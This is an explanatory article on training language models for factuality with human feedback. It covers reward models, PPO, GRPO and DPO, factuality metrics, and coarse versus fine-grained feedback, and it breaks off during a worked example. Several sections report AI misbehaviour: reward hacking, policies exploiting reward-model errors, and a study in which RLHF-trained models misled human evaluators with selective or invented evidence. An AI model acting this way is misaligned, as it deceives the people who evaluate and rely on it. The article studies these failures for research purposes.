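# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for factuality: reward design and coarse versus fine-grained feedback

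## What factuality feedback is and how it trains a model

Factuality feedback is a judgement of whether the statements in a language model's answer are true, used as a training signal. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. Nothing in this process ensures that fluent text is true, and models regularly produce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Factuality feedback aims to shift the probabilities to make true statements more likely and false ones less likely.

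Factuality feedback grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the release of ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces RLHF to 2017 experiments in which people compared short clips of a program playing Atari games and the program learned from their choices. Researchers later applied RLHF to language models, and after that to factuality.

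Ordinary pretraining is not enough to make a model factual, because it rewards the model for matching the wording of existing text. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. A model that almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is almost always right, but it gets a very high loss whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, will probably get a much lower loss, even though it is wrong more often. Feedback on finished answers can instead score whether they are true, regardless of how they are worded.

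General-purpose RLHF does not reliably make models more factual either. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that OpenAI's InstructGPT models invented fewer facts than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarisation and were slightly more truthful on a public test. But *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that RLHF can make models less factual, and the standard recipe has no term for factuality. For these reasons, researchers are interested in rewarding factuality directly.

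### From judgements to a reward

RLHF starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. They sample several answers to each prompt and ask people which are better. For InstructGPT, the labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The developers then fit a reward model to these comparisons: a language model whose output layer they replace with one that returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. For a pair in which people chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

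$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the function $\sigma$ is assumed to turn the gap between the two scores into the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss. This is a limitation for factuality because a reward model fitted to comparisons ranks answers, and one answer in a pair is preferred even when both are full of errors.

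Because checking facts by hand is slow and expensive, much factuality work replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that checks claims or answers against evidence. The rest of the training can stay the same.

In the last stage the model in training, called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, produces fresh answers, and an algorithm adjusts it to raise the expected reward minus a penalty:

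$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) penalty is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely as at the start therefore has about $2.3\beta$ subtracted from its reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to increase reward.

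The KL penalty is used because every reward is an imperfect measure of what its designers want. Without it, a policy can drift into reward hacking, where it raises the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In factuality training, the penalty also helps preserve what the model already gets right. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 0 to any answer that contradicts the evidence and 1 to every other answer, and they rely on the KL penalty to keep the starting model's correct answers likely.

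### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network alongside the policy. This value model estimates, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The difference between the reward that arrives and the estimate is the advantage, $A_t$. A positive advantage makes the token likelier and a negative one makes it less likely. To keep each step small, PPO maximises

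$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing further once its probability has risen by 20%. In standard RLHF the reward model's score arrives only at the last token. Any distinction between a good early sentence and a bad one has to come from the value model's estimates, and those may be poor.

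Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops the value model and saves the memory it takes up. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward measured against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose that two answers out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two good answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the rest get about −0.58. In the usual form, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. An answer can get a positive advantage even if half its claims are false, as long as the other answers in its group are worse. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the group gives no training signal. *A Review of DeepSeek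 Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) also describes a version that rewards intermediate steps, in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the algorithm of that name, DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers during training. It takes pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer and minimises

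$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big), \qquad s(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the reward model's loss with the score $r$ replaced by $s$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability at the start of training. Each update pushes the policy toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and pushes harder on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the update applies to every token. The loss only widens the gap between the two answers, and Lambert notes that in practice both can become less likely, the rejected one more so. DPO is usually offline, with pairs fixed before training begins, whereas PPO and GRPO are online and score answers the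 policy generates during training.

### Factuality, faithfulness and how to measure them

An answer is factual if its statements are true, as judged against reliable sources. It is faithful if a document supplied with the question supports those statements. Suppose a company report misprints last year's revenue. An answer that repeats the misprint is faithful but not factual. If the answer instead gives the true figure from another source, it is factual but not faithful.

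The literature does not use these terms consistently. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "grounding" for both properties. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) refers to factual errors, but its annotators judged answers against passages supplied with the question, so it studies faithfulness in the sense used here. The difference affects how far a result generalizes. A model can be faithful by reading a supplied document carefully, but without one it has only what it retained from pretraining, and feedback may do more to change which facts it states than to teach it new ones.

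Most measures begin by splitting an answer into claims, each a single checkable statement. Let $T$ be the number of claims and $S$ the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is $S/T$, and the hallucination rate of a long answer is usually $1 - S/T$. Precision does not measure how much an answer says. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that stating one fact correctly is far easier than stating fifty without an error, yet both earn a perfect score. They therefore also track the detail level, which is $S$. Detail level differs from length because false claims make an answer longer without increasing $S$.

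If $F^*(q)$ is the set of correct facts that a good answer to question $q$ should contain, coverage is the fraction of that set that appears in the answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set as latent. For most questions nobody has the list, so researchers use substitutes. Wang and colleagues write a checklist of required and optional points for each question. A substitute that takes less work is recall at $K$, defined as $\min(1, S/K)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims in the answer and $K$ is a fixed number of claims. Researchers often combine it with precision into a single score, F1@K. But recall at $K$ counts any supported claim, whether or not the question called for it, so it is closer to a capped detail level than to coverage.

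Abstention is declining to answer or saying "I don't know". For short questions with one right answer, graders commonly sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and the abstention rate is the share not attempted. If the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered incorrectly, as Chen, Asai and colleagues define it, a model can lower it by abstaining more. In research on abstention, such as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), "coverage" means how much a model answers instead of abstaining, whereas elsewhere it can mean how complete an answer is.

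### Four answers to one question

These measures can rank the same answers in different orders. Take the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" and four possible replies.

| Answer | What it contains | Claims | Supported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An account of his life and work, with two errors | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| B | Three facts about him | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| C | "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | undefined |
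| D | A line about him, then facts about immigration law | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |

In early experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model in training produced an answer similar to Answer D. Its response to the same question was that Wildes is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, followed by many correct facts about immigration law.

Precision and detail level don't settle which answer training should prefer. D ties with B for the highest precision and ranks first on detail level, yet most people who asked the question would reject it immediately and hesitate between A and B. Someone who wants a general impression may well choose A despite its errors, while someone writing an obituary would find B's three correct facts more useful. C is harder to judge because its merit depends on what the model knew. It is the honest reply if the model had nothing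 reliable to offer, but it withholds three true facts if the model could have produced B. No score computed from the answer's text alone can distinguish these two cases.

### What "fine-grained" can mean

Coarse feedback gives a whole answer one judgement or score, while fine-grained feedback gives separate ones to its parts or to separate kinds of error. The distinction covers four choices, and a method can be fine-grained in one respect and coarse in the others.

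Designers choose the unit that a person or verifier judges, which may be the whole answer, a sentence, a claim or a marked span of words. They also choose the unit that the reward model scores, which can be different. In the study by Wu and colleagues, annotators marked the exact words at fault. Two annotators seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so the researchers had their factuality reward model score sentences.

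Feedback methods also differ in credit assignment, which determines the words a reward or penalty applies to when the policy is updated, and in how many types of error they separate. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, one for factual errors and one for missing information. The last of these scores the answer as a whole, so separating types of error does not require small units of text.

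It is easy to overlook that a method can judge each claim separately but assign credit only to the whole answer. Tian and colleagues split each sampled biography into claims, estimate the truth of every claim, and average the results into one score per answer. The answer with the higher average becomes the chosen one in a DPO pair. Suppose answer A has ten claims, of which eight are true, and a rival answer has ten, of which five are true. The averages are 0.8 and 0.5, so A wins. DPO then makes every word of A more likely, including its two false claims, and every word of the rival less likely, including its five true ones. The twenty verdicts have been reduced to one preference. Much of the work that checks claims one by one combines fine-grained judgement with coarse credit in this way.

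GRPO also applies one advantage to the whole answer when its reward is a single number. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues check claims individually, then combine the counts with a relevance term to produce that reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues don't split the answer into claims, and instead have a verifier check all of it against retrieved documents. Their judgement is coarser, but GRPO receives one number per answer in both cases.

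When an answer contains a hallucination, a coarse penalty on the whole answer falls mostly on words that were not at fault. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model answered financial questions from supplied evidence, on average only 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were hallucinated. Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight sampled answers contained at least one answer with a hallucination. Instead of penalizing the whole answer, the paper's method traces each false claim back to the words that make it false. If an answer wrongly states that revenue fell by 11.4%, the method penalizes only the figure in that sentence.

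| Work | Unit judged | What one score covers | Words that receive credit | Kinds of error kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Claim | Whole answer | All words of both answers in a pair | One kind only |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Claim | Whole answer | All words, equally | Precision, detail and relevance, added into one reward |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Whole answer | Whole answer | All words, equally | One kind only |
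| Wu and colleagues | Marked words | Part of a sentence, a sentence or the whole answer | Last word of each scored part, then earlier words through PPO's advantage estimates | Three |
| Li and colleagues | Claim | The words at fault, or a whole supported claim | Those same words | One kind only |

Coarse credit is still useful because a false statement tends to appear more often in low-scoring answers than in high-scoring ones. Over enough samples, the updates on true sentences partly cancel, while those on the false statement add up. The training signal is noisier, and how much this matters in practice is an empirical question. With fine-grained credit, someone still has to decide how large each reward and penalty should be. Li and colleagues argue that penalizing false words without rewarding true ones can teach a policy to write less, and that a fixed bonus for every true word can teach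 it to pad its answers.

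## Asking people for overall preferences or for marked errors

People can give feedback on factuality by choosing which of several answers they prefer, or by marking the errors in one answer. In both cases, the policy can learn only from errors that people notice. In experiments from 2022 to 2024, people who judged whole answers gave factual errors little weight and often missed them, which is one reason to ask people to mark errors instead.

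### What InstructGPT's labelers rewarded

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs for InstructGPT. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the evaluation priorities were the ones the researchers really cared about.

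The paper's main result on factual errors comes from tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from the input. InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. These figures measure faithfulness to the input, and GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it had no fine-tuning. The supervised model from which RLHF started had learned only by imitating example answers, and it invented information less often than InstructGPT. Imitation therefore accounts for the whole improvement over GPT-3, and RLHF reversed part of it. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT overall.

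The InstructGPT models were slightly more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a public test, except for the smallest, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

RLHF also seems to have taught the models to hedge. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. The researchers had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favor hedging in general. The same model also hedged while accepting a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer and no hard scientific evidence, but still offered several theories. When a labeler ranks a cautious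 answer highly, the ranking doesn't record whether the question called for caution.

### Confident wording hides factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much factual errors affect the single overall score people give a text. It used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. Crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition, irrelevance and refusal to answer. A separate group rated the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

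The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each kind of error took off the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, far more than factual errors or errors in restating information from the request. A policy trained on such scores would earn more reward by answering every question than by getting the facts right. Crowdworkers also agreed least about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94), probably because factual errors take more work to find.

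In another experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that made models write either assertively or cautiously. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive text and fewer in cautious text. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

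These crowdworkers were answering a direct question about factual errors, so the bias can also affect fine-grained feedback. In another check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant, but no less likely to be true. Crowdworkers nevertheless marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance. Their general impression of the answer seems to have influenced their other judgements, so asking about each kind of error separately does not guarantee that people will judge each one separately.

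Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that confident wording raises ratings, or that better answers also sound more confident. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar ratings. But they compared only a few models, which differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

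### RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing

RLHF will reinforce wrong answers that sound right if people approve of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training, when no one is trying to produce a misleading model. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and they could read the passage. A second model wrote programs, and people had ten minutes to check each one. The researchers knew the correct answers and had thorough tests for the programs, so they could compare approval with correctness.

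The question-answering experiments used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this kind of task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the participants usually checked code.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval, in points | Human evaluation errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
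|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, people judged the trained model's answers wrongly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The figures for accepted wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

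The evaluators' comments suggest that the model misled them by supporting wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, often in arguments that were consistent but untrue. Training had in effect rewarded hallucinations that made an answer more persuasive.

Time pressure explains some of the failure to catch errors, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and few people can read that much carefully in three minutes. But giving more time to the people who supply the training data might not be enough. The evaluations used for the task-specific reward came from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, yet acceptance of wrong answers rose about as much as with the Chatbot Arena reward. The reward model may have failed to learn what the careful evaluators noticed. Wen and colleagues studied models that are small by current standards and scored a choice between two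 answers instead of each claim, so the size of the effect may differ for a stronger model writing a long factual answer.

### Collecting marked errors

Wu and colleagues tested the alternative, asking people to mark what is wrong with an answer. Their questions are short but ambiguous, and a good answer covers each reasonable interpretation. For example, "Who was prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two correct answers, because Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that year. Each question came with Wikipedia passages containing the relevant information.

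The dataset has 3,853 training questions, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The researchers first fine-tuned T5-large, a model with about 770 million parameters, on human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions. The model then answered the other 2,853, and workers marked the errors in one answer per question. The researchers chose 15 workers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification task.

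| Kind of error | Unit that the reward model scores | How often two workers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence, ending at a comma, a semicolon or the end of the sentence | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

The agreement on facts is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because most sentences have no factual error and two workers would often agree by chance. Under the instructions, workers also marked irrelevant phrases as irrelevant without checking whether they were true. Of the marked phrases, 76% were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and 24% were factual errors, so the 24% excludes any falsehoods in irrelevant text. Three-quarters of the answers lacked information that the passages contained.

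For comparison, the same workers gave overall preferences. They saw four answers to each question and compared all six pairs, with ties allowed. They were asked to base their preferences on any errors they could find, but did not have to mark the errors.

Marking errors and stating preferences each took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65 per question, or roughly $4,700 for all 2,853 questions. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. Workers stating preferences had to read four answers, while those marking errors read one but also pointed out missing information and rewrote the answer to correct it.

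### Turning the marks into rewards

Of the three reward models, the relevance model gives each sub-sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 otherwise. The factuality model does the same for each sentence, but also takes the passages as input. The completeness model learned its scores from pairs of answers.

The researchers used workers' corrected answers, rather than their preferences, to build the pairs for the completeness model. They matched the parts of each corrected answer to the most similar sentences in the passages and treated those sentences as the information a good answer should include. They then sampled four new answers, matched them to the passages in the same way, and paired answers that covered more of this information with answers that covered less, which produced 6,821 pairs.

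PPO needs a reward for every token. If $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_t$ is the prompt with all the text before that token, the reward is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $k$ is the reward model, $L_k$ is the number of segments it scores, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so each segment's score is added at its last token. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the KL penalty, which applies to every token.

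In an illustration from the paper, a model answers whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence states falsely that it takes longer, and the second states correctly that water boils at a lower temperature there. Both sentences are relevant. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the first sentence earns $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ at its last token. The second earns $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$, plus 0.3 because the answer is complete. An overall preference reward would give the policy only one number for both sentences, −0.35 in the illustration.

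PPO then passes credit back to earlier tokens. A token's advantage is the sum of later differences between the value model's predictions and what happened, with less weight on differences further away. A parameter $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight falls. After a search, the researchers chose 0.95 for fine-grained rewards and 0.99 for preference rewards. If there is no other discounting, a difference 20 tokens later has a weight of $0.95^{20} = 0.36$ for fine-grained rewards and $0.99^{20} = 0.82$ for preference rewards. Credit from a fine-grained reward is therefore concentrated near the segment that earned it, but some still reaches earlier sentences.

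These weights can reward the policy for adding a false sentence. Because every relevant sub-sentence earns 0.3, a false sentence made of two relevant sub-sentences earns $0.3 + 0.3 - 0.5 = +0.1$, slightly more than the policy would get by leaving it out. A true sentence of the same form would earn 1.1, so the policy still gets more reward for being accurate. Getting it to omit doubtful statements would require a larger penalty for factual errors or a smaller bonus for relevance.

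### Did marked errors give a better model?

The researchers compared four models on the test questions, scoring them with their own reward models. The relevance and factuality scores were each the share of segments with no predicted error, and the completeness score was an average.

| Model | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, fine-tuned on 1,000 written answers | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
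| Model fine-tuned on written answers to all training questions | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| Starting model plus preference rewards | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Starting model plus fine-grained rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

Fine-grained rewards raised the factuality score by 6.7 points and preference rewards by 3.2. The comparison is biased toward the fine-grained model, because that model was trained to raise the same scores that the table reports. A policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes, and scores from the same reward model will not reveal this.

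Human evaluation avoids that problem, although the evaluators were the workers who had supplied the training feedback. On 200 test questions, they found the fewest factual errors in answers from the model trained with fine-grained rewards. Preference rewards also greatly reduced factual errors but increased irrelevance and repetition. Workers judged the fine-grained model's answer more complete than the preference model's in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied.

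The overall comparison was closer. Workers rated the fine-grained model's answer better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, and called 45% a tie. On 200 questions, that is 61 wins and 49 losses, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The evidence that training on marked errors reduced specific faults is stronger than the evidence that people preferred the resulting answers. But the preference model had trained directly on overall preferences, so even a near tie on that measure is a respectable result for the fine-grained model.

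Wu and colleagues found that preference rewards reduced factual errors, whereas InstructGPT made up more information after RLHF than before. They gave annotators the relevant passages and told them to look for errors, while InstructGPT's labelers had to put helpfulness first. This suggests that coarse preferences can still carry useful information about facts when annotators have evidence to check them against, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the point.

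The preference reward model was also weak, predicting which of two answers workers preferred only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs. Wu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific fault. That may be true, but the completeness pairs came from a fixed matching rule, which could be easier to learn than people's choices. The factuality model's accuracy of 77.8% isn't comparable with either figure, because it classifies single sentences. In its training data, 68% of sentences had no error, so always predicting "no error" would have scored 68% there.

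InstructGPT's reward models predicted labelers' preferences about 72% of the time. They had 6 billion parameters, many more than Wu and colleagues' reward model, and learned from about 33,000 prompts. With a larger reward model and more data, Wu and colleagues might therefore have found that preference feedback compared better with marked errors.

### Relevance and completeness pull in opposite directions

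To find out what each reward contributed, the researchers retrained the model with one reward model removed. The results below are for the development questions.

| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
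| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers became very complete but much less relevant. Without the factuality reward, it answered briefly and directly but made more factual errors than the starting model. For example, when asked what it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, it answered about $2 billion, which the passage gave as the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation to victims. Rewards for other qualities can therefore make factuality worse, as also happened in later studies that used a language model to judge general quality.

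Changing the weight on one reward model, without removing any, can also improve one quality while worsening another. Wu and colleagues kept the factuality and completeness weights fixed and lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2. The average response length on the test questions rose from 75 to 110 and the factuality score from 0.760 to 0.860, while the relevance score fell from 0.637 to 0.425. The 10-point change in factuality is larger than the 3.5-point gap between preference and fine-grained rewards.

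Longer answers scored higher for factuality, even though they usually give a model more chances to make mistakes, because the model could copy from the supplied passages. Copied statements are almost certain to have support, whereas a model that answers in its own words may combine facts wrongly. The factuality model also made more of its mistakes on sentences that rephrased the passages heavily, which may have further reinforced copying. A model that answers from memory has no passage to copy, and a longer answer may take it further into subjects it has learned little about. The result is therefore not evidence that rewarding detail improves factuality in general.

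### Smaller units or separate kinds of error?

In the question-answering experiment, fine-grained rewards differed from the preference reward in two ways, either of which could explain the gain. They were given after each segment instead of at the end of the response, and they came from three models that each scored a different kind of fault instead of one model that scored overall quality. The KL penalty also differed, with $\beta = 0.3$ for fine-grained rewards and 0.2 for preferences, though the stronger penalty should have put the fine-grained model at a disadvantage if it had any effect.

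A separate experiment on toxic language isolates the timing of the reward more closely. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts that tend to produce toxic text. An automatic classifier, Perspective, gave text a toxicity score $P$ between 0 and 1. In the coarse version, the policy received $1-P(y)$ at the end of the text. In the fine-grained version, it received a reward after each sentence equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused:

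$$P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j).$$

When these rewards are added, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the toxicity before the first sentence minus the toxicity of the finished text. This total differs from the coarse reward only by an amount that does not depend on what the policy writes. Both rewards therefore favor the same texts, but the fine-grained one gives the policy earlier feedback on which sentences affected the score.

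The average maximum toxicity score among four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the coarse reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also took fewer training steps and kept the text more fluent. This is good evidence that earlier, more specific credit can help even when the judge and the kind of error stay the same. However, the KL settings differed here too, with $\beta = 0.3$ for the coarse version and 0.1 for the sentence version, because the researchers chose settings that gave similar fluency.

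Toxicity is also easier to locate than factual error. An insult is usually visible in the sentence that contains it, and Perspective can score it without consulting any evidence. A false date looks just like a true one, so a sentence-level factuality reward depends on how accurately the facts are checked. The texts were also short, at no more than 48 tokens. Testing whether finer-grained rewards also help with factuality would require an experiment that uses the same factual judgements in the coarse and fine-grained versions and changes only which words receive the reward.

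### Corrections as feedback

A correction shows where an answer is wrong and what the correct content is. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed asking annotators to improve an answer while changing as little as possible. For example, if an answer lists the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust as oxygen, silicon and iron, the annotator replaces iron with aluminum, rewrites a later sentence about iron, and leaves the rest alone. The original and edited versions form a pair in which most of the words are the same.

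Ordinary pairs can differ in style, length and content all at once, so a reward model has to work out which difference mattered. Minimal edits remove most of that ambiguity. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model that gives every token a score $r_t$ and averages the scores over the answer. If both versions have length $T$ and the unchanged tokens score the same in each, those tokens cancel and the loss becomes

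$$\mathcal{L} \approx -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in U} r_t^{\text{edited}} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in U} r_t^{\text{original}}\right),$$

where $U$ is the set of positions that the editor changed. Training then raises the scores of the new words and lowers the scores of the words they replaced. The cancellation is only approximate in practice. Edits often change the length, and a word can deserve a different score once the words before it have changed.

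In the experiments, the language model Claude-2 made the edits instead of people. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B with PPO and had Claude compare its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Standard RLHF won 46.5% of the comparisons. Training on edited pairs with one reward for the whole answer won 51.2%, and adding token rewards raised this to 51.6% (each figure ±1.8 points). Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the edited pairs. Token rewards did not clearly improve quality, but they cut PPO training time from four hours to two.

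The experiment measured general quality, as judged by Claude, rather than factuality. Claude may have favored the style of the edits because the editor came from the same model family. The results support minimal edits as a way to teach a reward model about differences between answers, but they do not show that the policy became more truthful. RLHF-V, a method for models that describe images, also uses corrections, with people correcting the segments of a description that are wrong. Later work on factuality applies token rewards more directly to false statements.

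### When finer feedback makes a worse model

More detailed feedback can also be a poor use of a limited budget. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared coarse and fine-grained feedback for training reward models that judge generated images. Fine-grained feedback asks about each quality separately, since an attractive image may not match the request. In some settings, it produced worse models than coarse feedback for the same budget. It was more helpful in controlled settings where the researchers knew in advance which attributes mattered. The results also depended on the choice of model and how well it captured what people meant by their feedback.

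The study by Wu and colleagues was close to such a controlled setting. The researchers defined the kinds of error in advance, chose careful workers and supplied the evidence needed to check each fact. They acknowledge that users of a public system would give much noisier feedback. Users asking about an unfamiliar subject would also lack the passages that made false statements easy to find, so they would have to search for evidence before marking any errors.

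## Checking claims automatically

Someone who has no passages to check an answer against must look for evidence on each claim. The cost of this work is the main reason automatic checking has largely replaced human labels in factuality training. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check biographies by three language models against Wikipedia. The average biography contained between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the model, and cost about $4 to check. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators judge each claim against pages from many websites. This cost about $7.50 per claim, or about $85 for an average answer of 11.3 claims.

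Training needs far more labels than evaluation does. To build preference pairs for DPO, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled 10 answers to each of about 4,000 prompts. At $4 per answer, human labels would have cost about $160,000. Online training also needs the labels quickly, because each update has to wait for the scores.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose a model writes: "King John granted Magna Carta on 15 June 1215. He did so at Windsor Castle, on a rainy morning. It is the noblest document in English history."

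An automatic verifier first extracts the claims from the answer. The answer's first sentence contains one claim, about the date, and the second contains two, about the place and the weather. The last sentence is an opinion, so a good extractor leaves it out.

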